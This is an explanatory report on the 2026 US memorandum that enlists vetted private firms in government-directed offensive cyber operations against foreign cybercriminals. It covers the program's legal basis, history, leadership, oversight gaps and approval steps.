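# The US program to enlist private companies in offensive cyber operations against foreign cybercriminals

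## What is the program, and how did it come about?

President Donald Trump created the program on 12 August 2026 by signing a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). It allows vetted American companies to hack foreign criminal groups under federal direction. The administration began to staff the program's leadership in mid-October, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). How the government would pay the companies and what legal protections they would have were still unresolved at that point.

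The National Coordination Center (NCC), part of the interagency Homeland Security Task Force, must create and manage the program. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, oversee the program and approve its operations. To become a participating company, a company must pass vetting and sign a contract with one of those departments. It may then act only against a target group, meaning a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against US interests and is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly directed by one.

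American firms have supplied the government with hacking tools and intelligence for years. The program is new in that the firms' own staff could break into a target's systems.

### Offensive operations and the law against them

Most cybersecurity work takes place on the defender's own network, where a company watches its traffic and blocks what looks malicious. An offensive cyber operation typically means taking action on somebody else's network. Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026), three lawyers at Jenner & Block, make this distinction in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, but add that some techniques are hard to classify. A honeypot, a decoy system that a defender sets up to observe intruders, stays on the defender's network. A beacon is a command that the defender hides inside a file. Once a thief has copied the file to another machine, the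 command runs there, on a computer that belongs to someone else, and reports its location.

The August memorandum covers two kinds of offensive operation. A surveillance operation is covert access to a system, without the owner's permission, mainly to collect information. An effects operation manipulates, disrupts, denies, degrades or destroys systems or the data on them. Copying a ransomware gang's list of victims from its server would be surveillance, and wiping the server would be an effects operation. The categories overlap slightly because the White House definition of surveillance includes "manipulation or temporary disruption" needed to gain or keep access, provided the intent is not to cause physical effects or to impair the usability of the target's infrastructure. An operation's classification therefore depends largely on its purpose and intent, not just the technique used.

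A private company that did either of these things on its own authority would probably be committing a federal crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. It also makes it a crime to knowingly transmit code or a command and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorization. Cooper and colleagues explain that the law protects essentially every device connected to the internet. A company that traced its stolen files to a criminal's server and deleted them would therefore risk prosecution. Even if prosecutors declined to charge it, the company could be sued, because the CFAA also allows civil claims for the same conduct.

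The program appears to use an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for the lawfully authorized work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, by placing the companies under such agencies' direction. This differs from hacking back, in which a victim, or a company acting for one, breaks into the attacker's systems on its own authority.

Until now, the government has largely kept offensive cyber operations to itself. The military's Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies have typically conducted them, according to *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025), a Bloomberg News report carried by Insurance Journal. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) write in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency have run many operations overseas,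 but for purposes other than law enforcement.

Law enforcement agencies, led by the FBI, have also gone after criminal infrastructure by taking down botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that a criminal controls remotely, and by cleaning malware from infected machines. They usually do this with a court's authorization, in coordination with foreign partners, or both. The FBI also conducts what it calls joint sequenced operations to degrade the capabilities of hostile hackers. At a March 2026 event covered in CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn't pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*, Brett Leatherman, who heads the bureau's cyber division, described companies' part in these operations, saying that every one happens because a victim came forward.

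Companies have long helped the government disrupt cybercriminals, but largely in a support role, according to NPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026). Government operators and analysts rely heavily on the threat intelligence and specialized hacking toolkits that private firms sell. Briefly's spring 2026 news summary, *National cyber director doesn't envision industry doing offensive hacking*, reports that the government had not directed companies to carry out intrusions themselves.

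### The losses behind the program

The administration justifies the program by the size of the harm. In a fact sheet issued on the day of the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the White House said that "American consumers" reported more than $20.8 billion in losses in 2025.

The fact sheet gives no source for the number, but it matches the total in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). IC3, the Internet Crime Complaint Center, is the FBI office that takes reports of online crime. In 2025 it received 1,008,597 complaints with combined losses of $20.877 billion, or about $20,700 per complaint. Losses had risen 26 percent in a year and had roughly tripled since 2021, when they were $6.9 billion.

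"Consumers" only loosely describes who lost the money. The FBI total includes $3.05 billion lost, mainly by organizations, to business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals hijack or imitate business email accounts to divert payments. It also includes losses from data breaches and ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's systems until someone pays). The fact sheet's emphasis on older victims is better supported, since people aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion, more than a third of the total.

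The breakdown by type of crime matters more for judging the program. Fraud accounts for 85 percent of the losses. Investment fraud alone cost victims $8.6 billion, including $7.2 billion from cryptocurrency investment scams, in which a criminal befriends someone online over weeks or months and then steers them to a fake trading platform. The FBI reports that organized enterprises in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using trafficked people as forced labor. Ransomware, the crime people most readily associate with hacking the hackers, accounts for only $32 million, less than 0.2 percent of the losses.

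The FBI's ransomware figure is certainly too low, because it normally leaves out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, as well as what victims pay repair firms. Some victims also report no amount, and IC3 does not count cases reported directly to an FBI field office. A hospital that shuts down for a week can therefore appear in the statistics with a loss of zero. Even after a large correction, fraud would remain a very large part of the problem. Fraud depends on persuading people to send money, so a company working for the program would often face call centers, fake websites and payment channels rather than sophisticated malware.

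The $20.8 billion also doesn't measure what the program's target groups took. It is the total of reported losses to all criminals, including domestic fraudsters, though it is lowered by the many victims who never report. The figure shows a large and fast-growing problem but gives little indication of how much of it a hacking operation abroad could reach.

### Hack-back bills and letters of marque

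Proposals to let companies strike at hackers are more than a decade old. Cooper and colleagues say the early campaign peaked around 2014, when government and industry were warning about the theft of intellectual property. Supporters called this theft the "greatest transfer of wealth in history" and said it cost the US economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

The opponents' case has changed little since then. They argued that the government would not be able to control what companies did inside a foreign network. A company could break a foreign country's law or provoke a foreign government. It could also hit an innocent third party, because criminals commonly route their attacks through other people's machines. Opponents also doubted the benefit, since criminal groups had already recovered from coordinated police takedowns.

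In 2017 Tom Graves, then a Republican representative from Georgia, introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. The bill would have amended the CFAA to give companies a defense against prosecution for using certain offensive measures against an attacker. Officials at the National Security Agency and the Justice Department doubted the value of involving private actors, and the bill did not become law.

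The first Trump administration loosened the rules for the government's own hackers. In 2018, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 replaced Presidential Policy Directive 20, which had required agencies to clear cyber operations with one another. Cooper and Chertoff write that the stated aim was to let military commanders conduct operations more freely. Under President Joe Biden, White House officials discussed contracting out offensive operations but did not settle on a policy, according to people who described the talks to Bloomberg.

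In 2025, Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, which would let the president issue letters of marque and reprisal against cybercriminals. The Constitution lets Congress grant these letters, which once licensed private shipowners to capture enemy vessels and live off the proceeds. Under the bill, holders could capture people and seize their property outside the United States if the president had determined that they belonged to a criminal enterprise responsible for cybercrime. The bill went to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. By August 2026, NPR counted two Republican members of Congress who had proposed legislation for cyber "privateers" since Trump's return to office.

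The hack-back and marque bills would have changed the law so that private parties could act more independently. The 2026 memorandum instead has the companies act on the government's behalf, without changing the statutes. Some advocates of privateering praised the memorandum online, although it grants nobody the powers they had asked for.

### A billion dollars and a change of tone

Congress funded offensive cyber operations before the administration had a policy for companies. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the large tax and spending law of 2025, set aside $1 billion for these operations. Insurance Journal noted that the law does not prescribe how to spend the money, and its reporting does not link the sum to private operators or to cybercrime. The sum is better read as a sign of priorities than as a budget for the program. Cooper and colleagues compare it with the administration's cuts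 of roughly $1.2 billion to civilian defensive cybersecurity budgets and about a third of the workforce at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks.

Officials began to speak more openly about offensive cyber operations. In September 2025, Alexei Bulazel, the senior director for cyber at the National Security Council, told a security conference that the administration was "unapologetic, unafraid to do offensive cyber."

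In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that the White House planned to enlist private businesses in operations against criminal and state-sponsored hackers. Its sources had seen a draft of the national cyber strategy, which was about five pages long and gave little detail on how the government would use the companies. They expected an executive order to follow, which could outline the firms' roles and give them more legal protection, and they thought legislation might also be necessary. But Michael Janke, a co-founder of the start-up incubator Datatribe, argued that legislation could shrink the existing gray area, which gave both the government and companies room to work.

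On 13 January 2026, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on using US cyber capabilities to deter and disrupt foreign attackers. Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which had published a task force report on offense and deterrence the month before, gave testimony titled *Defense through Offense* (2026).

### March 2026: the strategy and the executive order

On 6 March 2026 the administration released two documents. The first, the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), has one sentence on companies, a promise to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks." The strategy does not describe the incentives, and "disrupt" could mean anything from suing a web host to wiping a server.

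The strategy's sentence about companies supports two readings. In *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service read it as suggesting that companies would engage malicious actors "directly and independently" and likened it to the old hack-back debate. Cooper and colleagues, writing the same week, stressed that the text did not authorize companies to conduct operations at all.

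The second document was Executive Order 14390, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026). In it, Trump made it US policy to answer attacks on Americans with measures including "law enforcement, diplomacy, and potential offensive actions." He gave several cabinet secretaries 60 days to review legal and operational frameworks and 120 days, until 4 July, to submit an action plan naming the criminal organizations behind scam centers and cybercrime. The plan had to provide for an operational cell inside the NCC to coordinate federal efforts against these groups, "including by involving the private sector as appropriate."

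The choice of the NCC explains much of the program's later form. Trump had established the center through an order of 20 January 2025, "Protecting the American People Against Invasion," and it dealt with law enforcement and homeland security. By placing cybercrime there, the March order put the work under the Justice Department and Homeland Security, with the military in a supporting role. According to the order, the government wanted technical capabilities, threat intelligence and "operational insights" from cybersecurity firms to help it identify, track and disrupt criminals. Under that wording, the companies would assist with operations that the government carried out itself.

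Later in March, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director and the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity, also denied at a McCrary Institute event that he had in mind "companies engaging in a cyber offensive campaign." He said companies would "illuminate the battlefield" by sharing what they saw on their networks, and the government would use the information to respond faster. CyberScoop reported the remarks as a statement that the administration was not trying to enlist the private sector for offense.

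Defense One (2026) conducted nearly a dozen interviews with industry figures and former officials for an April article and found that there was still no settled view of where a company's role in offense should end and the government's begin.

### The August memorandum

Less than five months after Cairncross spoke, Trump signed a memorandum that authorizes participating companies to conduct surveillance and effects operations. This is hard to reconcile with the plain meaning of the March statement, because a company that breaks into a foreign server on federal instructions is doing much more than sharing information. At most, the two are consistent in that companies will not run their own campaigns, since any operational action must take place "exclusively" on the government's behalf and under its supervision.

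The White House memorandum cites the March order in its first paragraph and describes itself as the next step after it. A participating company sends a proposed operation to the NCC and may not act until the executive directors have reviewed the proposal and given their written approval and direction. They cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would be a use of force under international law. Companies may also make commercial agreements with other businesses, and with federal, state and local agencies, to learn of threats and then propose operations against them. For example, a bank that keeps losing customers' money to the same scam network could give its records to a participating company, which could draw up an operation against that network.

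Cooper and Chertoff see the program as closer to traditional defense contracting than to "free-wheeling" hacking back. They expect participants to be established defense and intelligence contractors and small firms that specialize in offensive work, with victim companies more often supplying information than taking part. The text seems to support this, since it gives no special weight to a victim's grievance and requires companies to have "proven performance of cyber operations" to qualify.

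In March, the Congressional Research Service listed the questions that had kept the hack-back debate from progressing. Among them were how the government would vet companies and choose targets, what liability protection companies would get, and what their insurers would do. The memorandum outlines how vetting and target selection would work, leaving the detail to operating procedures due by 11 October, but does not address liability protection or insurance. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis published the following week by CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort."

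### The government's argument for using companies

The administration argues that American companies have what the memorandum calls "scale, speed, and capacity" that give the country an offensive advantage, and that the government has underused them against criminal networks. The fact sheet attributes these networks' success to outdated frameworks, poor coordination between agencies and "the absence of meaningful consequences." By this reasoning, if criminals abroad seldom face arrest, the United States must impose other consequences on them often enough for them to notice.

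The stronger argument for enlisting private companies is scale. The FBI receives almost 3,000 complaints a day, while Cyber Command and the intelligence agencies must also deal with foreign states. In December, Bloomberg reported a growing view in the administration and the intelligence community that the country needed more capacity against hostile hackers, many of whom have state support. Private operators would add capacity and free the agencies for work that only they can do. Janke thinks many firms that sell defensive services could fairly easily use the same expertise for attack. The memorandum requires the program to admit both large companies, for their capacity, and smaller ones that may suit specialized tasks.

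One argument for involving companies is that they would speed up operations. Companies often see an attack first, because it happens on their networks or their customers', and a company that can turn its own observations into a proposed operation saves the time it takes to explain the threat to an agency. Small firms can also build or adapt a tool quickly. But the memorandum's approval process slows things down again. The executive directors have to review every operation, and the procedures must provide for checks with the State, Treasury, War and Justice Departments, other federal law enforcement and the intelligence community, so that one agency's attack does not spoil another's investigation. Cooper and Chertoff suggest that the administration may be acknowledging a need to move more slowly as it expands the program. Adding companies will help if the shortage is of skilled operators,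 but will lengthen the queue if it is of officials with the time and authority to approve an attack. The memorandum does require the NCC to use automation to streamline the program where it can, but neither the memorandum nor the fact sheet includes an estimate of how many operations the government now forgoes, or for which of these reasons.

People with experience in the field disagree about the rest. Joshua Steinman, who ran cyber policy at the National Security Council in Trump's first term, told NPR that many firms would see the program as a way to get more government work. Arthur Tellis, a former Defense Department staffer now at the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, expected companies to be better at surveillance than at disrupting criminal enterprises. If so, the program would mainly produce intelligence, a more modest benefit than the one promised in the fact sheet.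 Paul Rosenzweig, a Homeland Security official under President George W. Bush, called the memorandum "not an incomparably bad idea, but it's a bad idea," in part because the companies' operations will break the domestic law of the countries where they take place. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security firm Veracode, worried that an operation against a criminal's data center could also take down a hospital's servers.

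Federal control answers the oldest objection to private hacking, that nobody would be in charge. It does much less to address Wysopal's hospital example. A government hacker can make the same mistake, but a program meant to increase the number of operations will also create more chances for error unless the review catches them.

### A separate pilot at the Pentagon

The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027 contains a separate plan, a Pentagon pilot for contractor operators. Both the pilot and the program would put private personnel into offensive operations, but the pilot would be run by the military under legislation, while the program rests on a presidential memorandum and the existing powers of the Justice Department and Homeland Security. A later president could end the program unilaterally.

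Congress has already authorized the Defense Department to act in cyberspace against nation-state adversaries and Mexican criminal organizations, the Congressional Research Service notes. Companies in the August program, however, may not target a foreign government's own hackers.

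## Who will lead the program, and how far has it got?

The attorney general and the secretary of homeland security each choose one of the program's two executive directors. On 15 October 2026, nine weeks after Trump signed the memorandum, DiMolfetta reported in Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication on federal technology, that the administration was moving to fill the program's leadership posts. According to the article, the government was still preparing to enlist companies, and payment and legal protection were unsettled.

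It is not clear who, if anyone, held either directorship by early December. The memorandum names no candidates and sets no date for the appointments. It also does not call for Senate confirmation, so either department could appoint its director without a hearing or a public announcement.

The memorandum gave the executive directors 60 days from its signing, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures. That deadline applied whether or not anyone had taken up the posts. If the departments were still looking for directors when the staffing report appeared four days after the deadline, then either officials in temporary or existing roles wrote the procedures or the procedures were late.

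### A command center from an immigration order

The memorandum traces the National Coordination Center (NCC) to section 6(d) of Trump's January 2025 immigration order. ComplexDiscovery's *A program that does not exist yet*, an August article for lawyers and data-governance staff, examines that order's text. Section 6 sets up Homeland Security Task Forces in every state to act against cartels, foreign gangs and transnational criminal organizations inside the United States, pursue smuggling and trafficking networks, and enforce the immigration laws. Subsection (d) requires the attorney general and the homeland security secretary to provide a command center to coordinate them. The center got its present name later, and the order does not mention computers or cyber operations.

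The memorandum directs the attorney general and the homeland security secretary to each choose one executive director to run the program, because the two were already jointly responsible for the command center.

The center also came to offensive hacking with little background in the field. The executive order of March 2026 gave it its first formal cyber task, only five months before the memorandum. The center has relevant experience in getting several agencies to work on the same criminal group. But the program also needs people who can judge whether a piece of code will stay on the server it is meant for, and the center, which Trump created to coordinate state task forces, would probably have to borrow or hire them.

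Homeland Security may have trouble supplying a director and staff after the cuts at its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the agency was trying in June to hire a few hundred people over the following months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026). The memorandum gives CISA no specific role, so the secretary can look elsewhere in the department for them.

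The choice of departments also matters legally, because the US government normally conducts offensive cyber operations under Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the military, or Title 50, which covers intelligence. CSIS notes that the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, and Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis have Title 50 authorities but not Title 10 authority. Some of the program's work may also be closer to law enforcement than to military or intelligence operations. The executive directors will therefore have to establish which legal power each operation rests on.

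### What the executive directors may approve

The executive directors' power comes from a single provision of the White House memorandum, which delegates to them the authority to approve, "after coordination with each other," cyber operations that "personnel of their respective departments" conduct within the program. The provision does not let them approve an operation that would have a critical outcome, such as a death or an effect that amounts to a use of force.

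The word "personnel" makes it unclear who would conduct the operations, because the rest of the memorandum has companies conducting them. ComplexDiscovery says the text could mean either that companies do the hacking under government supervision, or that they build the tools and propose the targets while Justice and Homeland Security employees do the hacking. Lawyers at the firm Wiley Rein, writing two days after the signing, treated the question as unresolved. The answer matters to companies because a firm that never accesses a foreign system faces much less legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

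Most of the text supports the reading that companies do the hacking. The memorandum's main instruction is to create a program that authorizes participating companies "to conduct" surveillance and effects operations, and its definition of a participating company repeats this. The passages are consistent if a company's staff count as personnel of the department that holds its contract. The Justice and Homeland Security directors would then each approve the work of their own department's contractors. But the memorandum does not define "personnel." If the term excludes contractors, the delegation does not cover the operations for which Trump created the program.

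The division of power between the two directors is also unclear. The provision on delegated authority seems to let each director approve their own department's operations after consulting the other. A later provision requires "the Program Executive Directors" to review every proposed operation and approve it in writing, which seems to mean that both must sign.

The two readings lead to different results when the departments disagree. Suppose a Homeland Security contractor wants to wipe a scam network's server, but the Justice Department wants to keep watching it for evidence. The Justice Department can stop the operation if both directors must sign, but can only object if consultation is enough. The public text has no rule for breaking a deadlock, though the operating procedures or the memorandum's classified annex, which governs part of the workflow, may contain one.

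The memorandum does not allow the program's executive directors to approve operations with critical outcomes. It provides no way within the program for somebody more senior to approve one, so in practice a company could not get permission. It leaves the existing legal authority of departments and their heads intact, so the government's other powers to use force are unaffected. Press accounts have tended to describe the limit as a flat ban, which is a little broader than the memorandum's terms. The Record's *Trump taps cyber firms to go on offensive against criminals* (2026), for example, reports that officials "will not sanction" an operation that kills someone or amounts to a use of force.

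### The White House's part, and a change at the cyber office

The executive directors must establish the operating procedures in coordination with the Homeland Security Council, the White House body that brings agencies together on homeland security policy. The council also has a say in the standards a company must meet to join, but the memorandum gives it no role in approving individual operations.

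The National Cyber Director has a limited role in the program. The directors must send a status report within 180 days of the signing, and every year after that, to the National Cyber Director and the president's homeland security adviser, who is also deputy chief of staff for policy. The memorandum does not give the National Cyber Director a vote on operations or a specific part in writing the procedures. Yet Sean Cairncross, who held the post when the administration released its cyber strategy in March, had been one of the main administration officials publicly describing what companies would do.

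In June, before the memorandum, Nextgov/FCW reported that morale in Cairncross's office had fallen significantly. The people it spoke to attributed this partly to misgivings in government and industry about how the office was handling the overlap of AI and cybersecurity. Some staff were considering leaving, and Alexandra Seymour, a deputy policy official, had recently left.

Cairncross has since left too, and reports differ on who is replacing him temporarily. According to a news item listed beside an older GovCIO Media article, *White House Gets New Deputy National Cyber Director*, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was taking over as acting director. On 23 November, however, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton would run the office temporarily while Davies sought Senate confirmation as its permanent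 head.

Both reports could be accurate for different dates. Federal vacancies law generally bars a nominee from serving as acting head of the same office unless the nominee was already its deputy, which may be why the administration turned to Clayton. The November report is the better guide to the situation at the end of that month because it has a firm date and accounts for both people. It describes Clayton as interim head and Davies as the candidate for the job.

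The immediate effect on the program is probably modest, because the cyber office does not control it. But the office receives the first status report, and if the Senate has not confirmed Davies by 8 February 2027, that report may go to Clayton, who already has intelligence and AI duties. Clayton would be well placed to notice if a company's operation interfered with an intelligence agency's, but may have little time to study a program that two other departments run.

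### What has happened since the signing

The memorandum sets two dates for the program as a whole, and only one of them has passed. The table compares the program's main steps with what was publicly known about them by early December 2026.

| Step | Who is responsible | Deadline | Publicly known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the executive directors | Attorney general and homeland security secretary | None stated | Staffing was under way on 15 October |
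| Establish the operating procedures | Executive directors, with the Homeland Security Council | 11 October 2026 | No known confirmation that they are finished, and no known publication |
| Accept companies and sign contracts | Justice Department or Homeland Security | None stated | No known participating company |
| Approve a first operation | Executive directors | None stated | No known announcement |
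| Deliver the first status report | Executive directors | 8 February 2027 | Not yet due |

Paul, Weiss' *White House establishes program to allow private sector to engage*, a law firm's summary for clients, also gives 11 October as the due date for the operating procedures. The government has made no public announcement about them, but this is weak evidence that the directors missed the deadline, because the memorandum does not require the government to publish them. Parts of the procedures must also conform to the classified annex, and ComplexDiscovery warned companies in August that they might first see the program's binding terms during a contract negotiation.

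The unsettled questions in the October report also do not prove that the procedures were late. The memorandum lists fourteen things that the procedures must contain, including minimum standards for companies, reporting duties and an annual evaluation of each participant. The list does not include payment or protection from lawsuits or prosecution, so the procedures could be complete even if the government still could not tell a company what it would earn or who would pay if somebody sued.

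If the procedures are late, the directors cannot approve any operation until they are written, because the memorandum forbids approving an operation that does not comply with them. Missing the date has no other legal consequence. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so it is up to the White House to press the two departments.

There is equally little public information about which companies are involved. The Record asked the White House in August whether any had agreed to take part and got no response. TechCrunch asked the same question and got no immediate answer, according to ComplexDiscovery, which also found no participant named in coverage by SecurityWeek or BleepingComputer.

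A company that had agreed to join would have good reasons to keep its participation secret. Several experts told The Record they feared that foreign governments would go after employees who worked on the program. Some pointed to a Chinese citizen whom Italian police recently arrested while he was on vacation. Italy extradited him to the United States, where he is accused of working for a company that hacked American firms for the Chinese government. An American who hacks for the program could likewise be arrested and extradited while traveling abroad. CSIS adds that companies worry about retribution from criminal groups, especially cartels. The government might also prefer that its targets not know which companies are involved.

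Secrecy could therefore hide a good deal of activity, but the October report suggests there was little at that point. The administration was still staffing the program's leadership and had not decided how to pay companies, so it was unlikely to have many of them at work. It could have moved quickly in the seven weeks that followed, but no known report describes a first contract or operation.

### Who in Congress would watch the program

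The memorandum does not require anyone to inform Congress about the program. The status report goes to White House officials, and the executive directors need no Senate vote. Lawmakers still have some influence because the memorandum depends on money that Congress appropriates, and senators can ask how the cyber office would oversee the work when they consider Davies. Committees can also hold hearings, but there is no known hearing on the program itself since August. A House Homeland Security subcommittee discussed the use of US cyber capabilities in general in January, seven months before the program existed.

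The clearest objection so far has come from Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. In a statement to The Record the day after the signing, he said that the oversight procedures were unclear and that the legal implications for participating companies were a serious concern. Instead of a memorandum that "raises as many questions as it answers," he wanted the administration to work with Congress on the necessary authorities, legal procedures and resources.

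Part of this complaint was premature, since the operating procedures were not due for another two months. The complaint is stronger if the procedures stay secret, because members of Congress would then have to ask the departments for them. As a member of the House minority, Thompson cannot schedule a committee hearing on the subject without the majority's agreement.

It is also unclear which congressional committees should oversee the program. In their CSIS analysis, Nikita Shah and Emily Harding write that the homeland security committees oversee one of the two departments, the judiciary committees oversee the other, and the intelligence committees have a claim because the program may overlap with intelligence operations. They want the White House to settle the question of jurisdiction with congressional leaders. They also ask how members will make sure no issue is overlooked if all three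 sets of committees have jurisdiction.

On 15 July, four weeks before Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative Tim Burchett of Tennessee, both Republicans, introduced the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act. It would authorize private operators to act against foreign cyber threats, and ComplexDiscovery found a good deal of overlap with the program, including security bonds and record-keeping. Lee's bill went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and Burchett's to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and neither chamber has passed it. The Pentagon has a similar proposal, a pilot for contractor operators, in the annual defense bill, which the armed services committees write. The memorandum did not go through any of these committees.

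Splitting oversight between committees could make it harder to investigate an operation that goes wrong. For example, a company under contract to Homeland Security might use a bank's records to find and disrupt a criminal server, cutting off an intelligence agency that had been secretly reading the traffic. The homeland security committees could ask about the contract and the intelligence committees about the lost access. But each group might see only the records in its own area, and neither would have the authority to examine the whole decision.

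Shah and Harding also propose that the White House, preferably through the Office of the National Cyber Director, set metrics for judging whether the program's governance is adequate. In their view, it should decide at the end of the first year whether the Justice Department and Homeland Security are the right overseers or whether the director of national intelligence would be better. They do not specify the metrics, which could include how long the directors take to decide on a proposal, how often one agency's operation disrupts another's, and how many operations exceed their approved limits.

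The memorandum already requires companies to report on their operations, and it requires the executive directors to evaluate each company at least once a year and keep improving the procedures. But the directors also write the status report, so they would be assessing a program they run. An evaluation by the cyber office would bring in someone from outside the two departments.

Clayton's appointment complicates that proposal. As interim head of the cyber office, he would judge whether to move the program to the director of national intelligence, a post he also holds. The conflict would end if the Senate confirmed Davies before the first-year review, which would fall around August 2027.

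## How would an operation be proposed, approved and stopped?

No operating procedures have been published, so the memorandum is the best public guide to how an operation would run. It requires every step in the table below but does not number them. Legal authorization must come before approval, and approval before action. The public text does not specify when deconfliction, the check that an operation will not disturb another agency's work, happens.

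| Step | What the public memorandum requires | Where the missing detail would be |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting and contract | Minimum standards, and a contract with the Justice Department or Homeland Security | Operating procedures and the contract |
| Threat information | Disclosure to the NCC of agreements with clients and agencies | Operating procedures |
| Proposal | A standard template | Operating procedures |
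| Deconfliction and target check | Coordination across agencies, and a framework for ruling on targets | Operating procedures, which must conform to the classified annex |
| Legal review | Any necessary authorization, with a Justice Department review | Operating procedures |
| Approval | Review of every proposal, then written approval and direction | The approval document for each operation |
| Action | Government supervision and operational control | Approval document, contract and operating procedures |
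| Stopping | A halt and a report if the company exceeds its limits | Operating procedures |
| Reporting | Reports that keep the NCC "fully apprised" | Operating procedures |
| Re-evaluation | A review of each company at least once a year | Operating procedures |

Suppose a ransomware group controls its malware from a server rented from a commercial hosting company. The group's members live in one country and the server is in another, whose government has no connection to the group. A US trucking company the group attacked finds the server's address in its network logs and gives it to a security firm in the program. The firm wants to copy the group's files and decryption keys, then wipe the server.

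### Surveillance or effects?

The firm would copy the files in a surveillance operation and wipe the server in an effects operation. The White House definition of surveillance includes collecting information for a later attack, so the firm could use the first operation to prepare for the second. The definition of an effects operation also includes damage to physical equipment that a computer system controls.

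The allowance for temporary disruption makes some cases harder to classify. To copy the files unnoticed, the firm might have to switch off the server's logging for ten minutes. This manipulates the system, but it probably still counts as surveillance, because it helps the firm stay hidden and leaves the server usable. Taking the server offline for an hour to install a spying tool probably does not count as surveillance, because nobody could use the server in the meantime.

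A firm would not escape review by calling a disruption surveillance, because both types of operation need the same written approval. The label could still matter if the operating procedures apply a shorter template or lighter checks to surveillance. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, blurs the distinction by defining surveillance only with the passage on temporary disruption. It omits unauthorized access, the part of the definition that would ordinarily be a crime.

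Much of the wording comes from the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, better known as Presidential Policy Directive 20 or PPD-20, which President Barack Obama signed in October 2012. The National Security Agency refused to release the secret directive to the privacy group EPIC (2013), but the text is now public. Its definition of "cyber collection" nearly matches the 2026 definition of surveillance, but it also let operators conceal their activity "even if they create cyber effects." The 2026 version is somewhat stricter because it drops this phrase and adds the limit on physical effects and usability.

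### Joining the program and finding a target

Before the security firm could propose an operation, it would have to meet minimum standards for technical proficiency, proven performance of cyber operations, facility security, personnel vetting, and competence and reliability. The executive directors can add other standards. Wiley Rein's lawyers expect the agencies to implement these standards through requirements for past performance, compliance programs, facility clearances and cybersecurity certifications, possibly with restrictions on where and how a company may operate.

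"Proven performance" may be the hardest standard for a newcomer to meet. Breaking into a system without permission is normally a crime, so a company can build a lawful record only through government work or tests that the system's owner has agreed to. If the directors count only government work, few newcomers could qualify. The department that contracts with a firm may also require a bond.

The trucking company does not have to join the program. Under a commercial agreement, it can give the security firm threat information that it collected in the course of its normal business, such as its network logs and the ransom note. This wording does not seem to cover files that the company itself took by breaking into the server.

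The security firm must disclose all its agreements with clients and public agencies to the NCC. This should help reviewers notice when a firm proposes an operation because a paying client wants it rather than because the target is especially harmful. CyberScoop reported in August that Jason Kitka, a former Cyber Command official, called the memorandum "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats." His criticism is strongest if firms earn money for each proposal or operation, which the memorandum leaves open.

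### The proposal and the checks on it

The firm would use a standard template to submit an operations "package," a term the memorandum does not define. Cooper and Chertoff take it to mean a proposal that identifies the targets and describes how the firm would carry out the operation.

PPD-20 gives some idea of what a thorough template would cover. It directed officials to compare a proposed operation with alternatives such as ordinary network defense, and to weigh the intelligence they might gain or lose, the risk of retaliation and how intrusive the method was. They also had to consider where the effects would occur, who owned and used the affected networks, and whether to notify the owners or the host country.

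For the rented server, the reviewers would want to know whether the hosting company is an accomplice or an ordinary business with one bad customer, and whether other customers use the same physical machine. If the host would shut the server down after a phone call or a court order, there may be no reason to hack it. PPD-20 generally reserved defensive effects operations for cases where network defense or law enforcement would be insufficient or too slow. The public text of the 2026 memorandum has no equivalent test, although the operating procedures could add one.

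Deconfliction might reveal good reasons to wait. The FBI could be weeks away from seizing the server with the host country's police, or the Treasury Department could be tracing ransom payments through it. The operating procedures must contain an "adjudicatory framework" that confines operations to target groups and takes account of other agencies' interests. The framework would have to determine whether this gang counts as a target group. Because the workflow and the framework must conform to the classified annex, outsiders do not know who decides, how long an agency has to object, or whether an objection can block the operation.

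The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (2026) lists several questions the procedures would need to answer. How confident must reviewers be that a target is what it appears to be? What happens if nobody knows where a server is, or if legitimate users share it?

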